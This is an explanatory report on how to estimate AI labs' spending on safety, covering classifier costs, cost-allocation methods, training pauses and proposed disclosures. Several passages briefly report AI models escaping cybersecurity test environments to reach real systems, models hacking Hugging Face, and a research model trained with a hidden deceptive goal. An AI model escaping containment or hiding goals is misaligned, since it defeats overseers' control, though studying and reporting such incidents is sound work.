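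Capability tests may run for many hours. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four of Anthropic's models escaped their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. At $22.50 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's nine-agent safety project, a 34-hour session would cost $765. A thousand such sessions would cost $765,000, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run.

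Researchers who need to retrain the model spend more. In 2023, a Vox writer watched Evan Hubinger of Anthropic plan a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard preference training would remove the deception. The experiment takes two extra rounds of training, one to create the hidden goal and another to try to remove it, but neither repeats the pretraining.

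### Safeguards that run during deployment

The cost of misuse classifiers, which check requests and answers for dangerous content, grows with the number of customers rather than the number of safety researchers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version performed about as well in simulated tests and raised refusals by only 0.38%. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* reports that the updated version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

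Anthropic called that extra cost moderate, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the successor system, acknowledges that it limited the system's practical use. The successor runs a check that needs little compute on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. It also uses linear probes, which are simple calculations on the model's internal activity. The model already produces that activity when it answers, so the probes add very little to the cost.

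OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarised the paper, says the successor needs 3.5% as much extra computing as the older system. Since the older system added 23.7%, the successor would add about 0.8% to the computing needed to run the model. NeuralTrust, another vendor, puts the figure at about 1%. NeuralTrust also describes a monitor that shares the main model's calculations and retrains only one layer. It matches a separate classifier with about 4% of the computing.

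Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. Checking all of those customers' traffic would have added roughly $560 million with the older classifiers and about $20 million with the newer ones. Both estimates are rough because the $2.38 billion already includes the cost of whatever safeguards Anthropic was running.

The cheaper system also seems to work better. According to OwnYourAI's summary, the rate at which testers found serious vulnerabilities fell by nearly three-quarters. A lab that switched could therefore cut its safety spending by hundreds of millions of dollars and improve its protection, possibly without changing its safety headcount.

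Anthropic monitors its own research agents too, but has not published the cost. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the monitor blocked more than 21,000 of the agents' decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. Some of those may have been ordinary mistakes, such as deleting a colleague's files, and preventing such mistakes also helps the research teams.

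### Dividing the cost of a run

Suppose a lab spends $1,000 million on a training run for a product and another $20 million on safety work on the resulting model, for a total of $1,020 million. Three common ways of dividing that total give very different figures for safety's share of spending.

The incremental cost of safety is the total minus what the lab would have spent without the safety work:

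1,020 − 1,000 = $20 million

The lab would save this amount by cancelling the safety work. A donor needs the same figure to know how much extra money the lab is putting into safety.

The stand-alone cost includes the run, because the safety team could not do this work without the model:

1,000 + 20 = $1,020 million

If an organisation with no product to sell, such as a government laboratory, had to train the model itself, its costs for the same safety work would include the full cost of the training run.

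The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, treats safety and product as two parties sharing a bill. They arrive one at a time, and each pays whatever its arrival adds. If product arrives first, it pays $1,000 million and safety adds $20 million. If safety arrives first, it pays $1,020 million and product adds nothing, because the model already exists. Averaging over the two orders gives:

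Safety: (20 + 1,020) ÷ 2 = $520 million

Product: (1,000 + 0) ÷ 2 = $500 million

The Shapley value answers a question about fairness: how should two parties divide the bill if both need the run and neither has priority?

The table applies each method to both parties.

| Method | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Stand-alone cost | $1,020 million | $1,000 million | $2,020 million |
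| Shapley value | $520 million | $500 million | $1,020 million |

Only the Shapley values add up to what the lab spent. The sum of both parties' incremental costs omits the shared training run, while the sum of their stand-alone costs counts it twice.

The Shapley value depends on how an estimator defines the parties, though. If the lab sells a chatbot and a coding tool that both need the run, and the estimator counts them as two parties instead of one, safety's share of the run's cost falls from half to a third. Its total charge falls from $520 million to about $353 million, although the lab has done nothing differently.

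The result also depends on whether safety research needs a frontier model. Suppose the safety team could have done equally useful work on a model that cost $100 million to train. The team would then pay $120 million if it arrived first and $20 million if it arrived second, for an average of $70 million. That is $450 million less than if it needed the frontier model.

If safety made up 16% of the research staff, allocating costs by headcount would assign it $163 million. This amount is between the incremental and stand-alone costs, but it isn't an estimate of either.

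### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has argued for years that safety research needs frontier models. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Vox in 2023 that this research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on them. He thinks researchers need a real system to test their ideas against.

Hubinger's paperclip project illustrates this. Kaplan suggested that training might remove simple deception just because it is inefficient. Hubinger replied that if the deception did disappear, he couldn't be sure he had tried hard enough to create it. A small model makes this problem worse because it may simply not be capable enough to deceive anyone.

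If Anthropic is right, safety research would require a frontier training run even on its own, so there is a case for counting part of the run's cost as safety spending. But the argument shows only that safety researchers need access to a frontier model, which their employer doesn't necessarily have to build. Vox noted that Anthropic's case for raising billions of dollars to do safety research could look self-serving.

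The argument is also hard to limit to safety. In its institute's research agenda, Anthropic applies the same logic to studying AI's effects on security, the economy and society. If the people doing that research also need the frontier model, the cost of the training run is split three ways and safety's share falls to a third.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives another reason for staying at the frontier. He says competitors copy Anthropic's responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell them they chose Anthropic for those practices. On this view, an expensive model helps safety even if no safety researcher studies it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responds that Amodei admits a lab can have this influence from second place, and that Anthropic's presence in the race also encourages others to go faster. If a lab can have this influence from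 second place, the influence doesn't justify the cost of being first.

Critics of counting part of a training run's cost as safety spending argue that the lab would have trained the model anyway. Anthropic's own filings support this argument. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic says in its draft prospectus that new models drive customer usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. thezvi reads the public version as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with those plans would very likely still train frontier models if it closed its safety teams.

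Critics also object that the run makes AI more capable, and so possibly more dangerous. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development, beginning with their work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anyone who agrees will find it perverse to count half of a frontier run as safety spending. But this objection is mainly about whether the run does more good than harm, and a safety project could still need a run that is harmful overall.

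Several kinds of evidence would help settle whether a run would have gone ahead without the safety work:

- Budget papers that approved the run, which would show whether the case for it rested on expected sales.
- Any change that safety researchers obtained in the size or design of the run. If the lab would otherwise have spent $950 million instead of $1,000 million, the incremental cost of safety is $70 million, not $20 million.
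- Large models that the lab trained for research and never intended to sell. Safety might reasonably bear most of the cost of such a model if safety researchers were its main users.
- The size of the runs at competitors with few safety staff. If they train similar models, commercial reasons are probably enough.

Outsiders can see only some of this, mostly the last item, and for any model that a lab sells, what they can see supports the critics. Anthropic recently delayed the start of a pretraining run for safety and security reasons but still intends to do it, which fits the same pattern.

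Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first. If Anthropic would not exist without that aim, then in one sense all its spending is incremental to safety, including advertising. This reasoning may matter to someone judging the founders' decision, but it makes the spending share 100% by definition, so the share can't be used to compare years or labs.

### Work done by outsiders

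Some safety spending pays for people who don't appear in a lab's staff total. Anthropic invited 183 outside testers to try to break an early version of its classifiers over two months, and NeuronFeed reports that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. That is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Counting each tester as one safety worker would add more people than the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found at the whole company.

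Anthropic offered testers rewards of up to $15,000 each. If every tester had won the maximum, Anthropic would still have paid only $2.7 million. No tester found a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

Labs also hire specialist firms. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that a testing partner's mistake left the internet connected during the cybersecurity tests from which Anthropic's models escaped. Any fee the partner charged is part of Anthropic's operating expenses, but the partner's employees aren't part of Anthropic's headcount. The same is true of workers at outside firms who compare answers for preference training, although only part of their work concerns safety.

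Independent evaluators are beginning to do work that a lab's own risk team used to do. METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk assessors.

If the lab pays these evaluators, its safety spending rises but its safety headcount doesn't. Neither rises if donors pay them, even though more safety work is being done at the lab. The lab's employees still have to spend time answering questions and setting up secure access. thezvi thinks these demands help explain why labs have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised, since protecting trade secrets makes it "expensive and annoying". A donor who adds up safety spending across the field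 should count each evaluator once, under whichever organisation pays.

### The cost of a pause

A lab can also give up time and revenue for safety without recording any safety expenditure. Kahn (2026) notes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January.

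A pause doesn't necessarily change a lab's computing bill. If the lab rents its chips under fixed contracts, it pays the same rent whether they are training a model, serving customers or sitting idle. Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, so it could use the spare chips to serve more customers and might earn more in the short run.

The larger cost is probably the later release of the new model. If the model would have raised Anthropic's revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost roughly $780 million in sales at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion. That is more than the $526 million the carve-out gave for the whole quarter at a 3% headcount share. However, the 10% is invented, and some customers might buy later.

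Amodei describes the harm from a six-week delay mainly as lost lead. He calls six weeks substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Nobody has published a dollar value for either delay.

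Anthropic's share price doesn't provide an estimate of the delay's cost. The shares closed up 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but that doesn't necessarily mean investors saw no cost in it. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes.

Outsiders can't check the length of the delay either, since Anthropic set both the original date and the new one. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. thezvi accepts that it sometimes does so, but says at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

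Even a genuine pause may have more than one purpose. NDTV reports that the delay described in the prospectus was meant to protect both the model and Anthropic's intellectual property from theft. A company unconcerned about dangerous AI would also want to protect its trade secrets, so the whole cost of the delay shouldn't necessarily count as safety spending.

Pausing tests for safety reasons can reduce a lab's recorded safety spending. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations after its models escaped their test environments. Anthropic's safety spending would have fallen if it spent less on testing as a result.

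Lost revenue also doesn't belong in safety's share of spending, because it isn't money the lab spent. If a lab with a $2 billion budget spent $100 million on safety and lost $300 million in sales during a pause, safety's share would still be 5%, and the $300 million would need a separate line.

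## How to adjust the estimate

An estimator can fix most of the carve-out's faults by applying the headcount share only to costs that grow with staff and estimating the safety teams' computing costs separately. The result still depends on assumptions, but readers can see each one and replace it if a lab later discloses the actual figure.

### The steps in order

1. Define safety work and choose a period. Use the same definition for staff, computing and outside contracts.
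2. Match the staff total to the budget. If the budget covers six months, use the average number of staff over those months, and leave out anyone whose pay isn't in the budget.
3. Split the budget into staff-driven costs, research compute and everything else. Staff-driven costs are pay, benefits, and costs such as offices and software that grow with the number of employees.
4. Multiply staff-driven costs by the headcount share, adjusted for any difference in pay.
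5. Multiply research compute by safety's share of research compute, which has to come from evidence about computing.
6. Add the extra cost of safeguards that run while customers use the models, and any payments to outside testers and evaluators.
7. Report the cost of shared training runs as a separate range.
8. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for the uncertain inputs, and publish the range.

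Steps 4 to 6 amount to one formula:

Safety spending = (p × S) + (a × R) + D

S is staff-driven costs, R is research compute, and D is the extra cost of safeguards and outside work. Safety's share of research compute is a, and its share of staff-driven costs is p. If safety staff earn the same as everyone else on average, p equals the headcount share, h. If they earn w times as much, their share of pay is hw ÷ (hw + 1 − h).

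The formula leaves out marketing, legal settlements and most of the cost of serving customers because they would be about the same without a safety team. Anthropic's 2025 operating loss included $1.5 billion for settling Bartz, a copyright case, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. At a 3% headcount share, the carve-out counts $45 million of that settlement as safety spending.

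Step 2 matters most at a company that is growing quickly. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* divides Anthropic's third-quarter personnel costs of $1.711 billion by 5,300, the headcount on the last day of the quarter, which gives about $322,000 per employee. Headcount had grown by about 170% over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If it grew at a steady rate, Anthropic had about 4,700 employees in the middle of the quarter, and the average cost was about $366,000.

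### Anthropic in the first half of 2026

Anthropic's accounts supply some of the inputs for the first half of 2026, and the estimator has to assume the rest.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating costs | $17.0 billion | Accounts: revenue plus operating loss |
| Personnel costs | $3.1 billion | Accounts: nine months minus the third quarter |
| Other staff-driven costs | $0.9 billion | Assumption |
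| Research compute | $4.5 billion | Assumption |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% | Anthropic's figure for one week in July |
| Headcount share | 10% or 3.4% | Assumption, or Glass.ai's upper limit for four labs |
| Pay of safety staff relative to others | Equal | Assumption |
| Safeguards and outside work | $0 | Assumption, changed below |

TechRadar reports personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months, and subtracting the third quarter leaves $3.1 billion for the first half. About $1.9 billion of the half year's costs remtain after computing, personnel, partner fees and marketing. The table's figure of $4.0 billion for staff-driven costs includes personnel costs and half of that remainder, on the assumption that this half grows with staff.

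The $4.5 billion for research compute is about half of Anthropic's computing bill. It is lower than Tom's Hardware's estimate of $5.93 billion because that figure includes some internal use that isn't research.

The 6% covers a single week, almost two weeks after the half year ended, and it measures computing rather than dollars. If safety jobs ran on older chips that cost 30% less for the same amount of computing, safety's share of the money would be 4.3%.

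With a headcount share of 10%, the carve-out gives:

10% × $17.0 billion = $1.70 billion

The adjusted method gives:

(10% × $4.0 billion) + (6% × $4.5 billion) = $0.40 billion + $0.27 billion = $0.67 billion

That is 3.9% of operating costs. With a headcount share of 3.4%, the carve-out gives $0.58 billion and the adjusted method gives $0.41 billion, or 2.4% of operating costs.

If Anthropic grew steadily, it had about 3,200 employees at the end of March, the middle of the half year. A 10% share would mean 320 safety staff, and 3.4% would mean about 110, close to the 119 that Glass.ai counted. Anthropic said that count was materially too low, so the true share may be between 3.4% and 10%.

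### Where the two methods agree

Both methods apply the headcount share to the $4.0 billion of staff-driven costs, so they differ only on the other $13.0 billion. The carve-out counts a fraction h of that as safety spending. The adjusted method counts $0.27 billion, whatever h is. The two are equal when:

h × $13.0 billion = $0.27 billion

h = 0.27 ÷ 13.0 = 2.1%

The carve-out exceeds the adjusted estimate by $130 million for each percentage point above 2.1%, and is lower than the estimate below 2.1%.

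With 3,200 employees, 2.1% is about 67 people, between the two published counts of Anthropic's safety staff. With Glass.ai's count of 119, the carve-out is too high. With the field survey's count of 40, or 1.25% of staff, the carve-out gives $0.21 billion, compared with $0.32 billion from the adjusted method. The second comparison is less reliable because the survey's narrow definition doesn't match the work behind the 6%. Still, whether the carve-out overstates or understates safety spending depends on who counts as safety staff.

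### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from the $0.67 billion estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high values | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safeguards for customers' traffic | $0 to $0.56 billion | $0.67 billion to $1.23 billion |
| Share awards | Excluded, or including $2.9 billion not yet recorded | $0.45 billion to $0.96 billion |
| Headcount share | 3.4% to 15% | $0.41 billion to $0.87 billion |
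| Safety's share of research compute | 3% to 12% | $0.54 billion to $0.94 billion |
| Pay of safety staff relative to others | 0.75 to 1.5 times | $0.60 billion to $0.80 billion |
| Staff-driven costs | $3.1 billion to $5.0 billion | $0.58 billion to $0.77 billion |
| Research compute | $3.5 billion to $5.93 billion | $0.61 billion to $0.76 billion |

The cost of safeguards has the largest effect, mainly because outsiders don't know whether Anthropic was running its older classifiers (about $560 million) or the newer ones (about $20 million). The higher figure applies only if most traffic still went through the older ones. In that case, the carve-out and the adjusted method would give the same result at a headcount share of 6.4% instead of 2.1%.

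The 6% may already include the cost of monitoring Anthropic's research agents, so an estimator should check before adding it. Outside testers would change the estimate much less. Even ten tests that each paid out $2.7 million, the maximum for Anthropic's classifier test, would add only $27 million.

The values in the row for share awards depend on which awards are counted. The awards that Anthropic recorded made up more than two-thirds of its personnel costs. The high value adds the $2.9 billion charge that NDTV Profit reported for awards not yet recorded. Some of that charge was for work done before 2026, so adding all of it overstates the cost for the half year.

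An error in the staff count affects the adjusted estimate less than it affects the carve-out. Raising the headcount share from 3.4% to 15% roughly doubles the adjusted estimate but more than quadruples the carve-out, from $0.58 billion to $2.55 billion.

Setting every input except share awards to its lowest or highest value gives a range of $0.2 billion to $2.2 billion. That is a useful outer limit, but it assumes every error runs in the same direction. It is more informative to give a separate range for each definition of safety work, letting safety's share of research compute vary from 3% to 12% in both:

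- Under a narrow definition, with a 3.4% headcount share and no safeguards for customers' traffic, Anthropic spent $0.27 billion to $0.68 billion on safety.
- Under a broad definition, with a 10% headcount share and $0.02 billion to $0.56 billion for safeguards, it spent $0.56 billion to $1.50 billion.

The narrow range includes the carve-out's $0.58 billion, but the broad range excludes its $1.70 billion. Both ranges depend on the other assumptions, and the narrow one may still be too high because the 6% includes evaluation work that a strict definition would leave out.

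The estimate should list shared training runs separately. If frontier training runs took a fifth of research compute, or $0.9 billion, an estimator could reasonably assign safety anywhere from none to all of that amount, depending on the question. The main estimate would then be $0.67 billion plus $0 to $0.9 billion for shared runs. The total would be at most $1.57 billion, still less than the carve-out's $1.70 billion.

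### When nobody knows the compute share

Unlike most labs, Anthropic has published a compute share. For a lab that hasn't, an estimator should give a minimum based on staff-driven costs, then add computing costs under several scenarios.

The minimum estimate of safety spending is the headcount share multiplied by staff-driven costs. Without the 6%, Anthropic's minimum would be about $105 million for the half year, which is a 3.4% headcount share multiplied by the $3.1 billion of personnel costs alone. This figure is a true minimum only if the people counted work full time on safety and earn at least average pay, so a cautious estimator would use a low count.

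If a lab doesn't publish its staff costs either, the salary method can supply the minimum. Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI, at $600,000 each, gives $120 million a year. Leaving out computing helps keep this figure below actual spending. The $600,000 is probably low too, since Anthropic's personnel costs came to nearly $1 million per employee in six months.

For the scenarios, the estimator chooses several compute ratios and turns each into a share of research compute using the pay formula above, with the compute ratio in place of w and safety's share of research staff as h. In the imaginary lab from earlier, safety makes up 5% of all staff and 16% of research staff. The lab spends $600 million on pay and other non-compute costs, so the minimum is $30 million. It also spends $900 million on research compute.

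| Compute ratio | Safety's share of research compute | Cost of that compute | Total with the $30 million minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | $17 million | $47 million |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | $78 million | $108 million |
| 1 | 16% | $144 million | $174 million |
| 2 | 27.6% | $248 million | $278 million |

The estimator should publish the minimum and the scenarios but no single best estimate. The midpoint of the table is about $160 million, but it falls to about $110 million without the last row, and too little is known about the lab to tell whether that row belongs. The carve-out's $100 million for this lab is within the range, but it relies on a compute ratio a little below 0.5, which anyone using the figure would have to defend.

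### Using Anthropic's share for another lab

Multiplying another lab's budget by Anthropic's 3.9% could give the wrong result if the two labs divide their spending differently. To show how much the budget alone changes the result, the table below uses a 10% headcount share and a 6% share of research compute for the safety team in every row. It counts only personnel as staff-driven costs, because Epoch AI lists staff separately from other costs for the two Chinese companies. This lowers Anthropic's share for the half year from 3.9% to 3.4%.

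| Company and period | Research compute as a share of costs | Personnel as a share of costs | Safety's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 27% | 18% | 3.4% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 28% | 10% | 2.7% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 45% | 15% | 4.2% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 59% | 23% | 5.8% |

The 3.4% would overstate safety spending by more than 25% even in Anthropic's next quarter, because total costs rose by 65% between the second and third quarters while personnel costs fell slightly, from $1.857 billion to $1.711 billion. The third-quarter row assumes that research again took half of the computing bill, which Sacra puts at $9.863 billion. At Z.ai, which had few customers to serve, the 3.4% would understate safety spending by about 40%.

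Multiplying the table's shares by the $34 billion of costs in the OpenAI income statement that capefearadvisors discusses gives $0.9 billion to $2.0 billion for safety. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because OpenAI may have a different headcount share and give its safety staff a different share of computing.

A lab can also quickly change the share of its compute that goes to safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal to slow AI development with a second hypothetical disclosure, in which capability research falls from 64% of the lab's computing to 19% and other research rises from 4% to 11%. If all the other research is safety work, safety's share of research compute rises from 5.9% to 37%, and the lab could make that change without hiring anyone.

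An estimator can still use Anthropic's 6% as one scenario for another lab's research compute, provided that the budget and staff count come from that lab. For the budget, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much computing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use for research and for inference. The estimates cover the computing each developer uses rather than the chips it owns, so they suit labs that rent. The estimator would still have to convert computing into dollars and would still need a figure for safety's share.

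### Disclosures that would replace the assumptions

A lab could remove most of the guesswork by publishing five figures for the same period as its accounts:

- The number of safety staff, in full-time equivalents, with a definition and the matching staff total.
- The pay and benefits of those staff, with share awards shown separately.
- The cost of research compute.
- Safety's share of that compute, with work that serves both safety and capability listed separately.
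- The cost of safeguards for customers' traffic and of outside safety work.

A single dollar figure for safety spending would be simpler, but outsiders couldn't compare two labs' figures unless both labs explained what they counted.

Several proposals from 2026 would supply the compute share, though none covers staff or pay. The estimate above uses one week to represent half a year. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would provide 13 reports over the same period. Each report would include the method, the auditor's unresolved discrepancies, an estimated error rate and an explanation of how the lab converted different chips into a common unit. That conversion measures computing rather than price, so an estimator would still need the cost of each type of chip.

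The proposed categories differ slightly from the ones used here. Dean and Larsen count evaluations and the text that models generate during reinforcement learning as internal inference, but the estimates above include both in research compute. They divide internal inference into safety and capability, so an estimator could move the safety part to research compute. They put idle chips in a separate category, which makes up 7% of computing in the first invented disclosure. The lab pays for idle chips too, so the estimator would have to decide how to divide that cost.

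Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they used. Outsiders could then apply their own definition of safety to these projects. If 24 of the 30 qualified, safety would make up about 80% of the computing used outside capability research, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points.

Where a lab publishes the figures affects how far outsiders can trust them. Dean and Larsen would have labs start by disclosing them in the safety framework that large AI developers publish under SB 53, a California law. They want the disclosure to move as soon as possible to financial filings or a dedicated regulation, where a false statement would carry real liability. Financial filings would help an estimator most, because the compute share would then cover the same months as the costs.

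*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for more transparency, but the aim is to show the government and the public how far AI research has been automated. That information would help account for AI agents, which a staff count leaves out, though it wouldn't necessarily show how much of the agents' work was on safety.

Anthropic could publish the figures without waiting for a rule. It plans to keep reporting its compute measurements, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first of an annual series on progress towards the company's charter, beginning with the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". The next edition could include how many dollars Anthropic spends on that work.

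The compute proposals could also become law in a form that doesn't help with this estimate. Westover and Sheffield suggest that if their definition proves hard to apply, regulators could drop the exemption for narrow safety work and count it as capability work. That would make a limit on capability research easier to enforce, but the published total would no longer show safety's share. Lifland considers outside verification essential and publication only desirable, so a regulator could adopt the core of his proposal without publishing any new figures.
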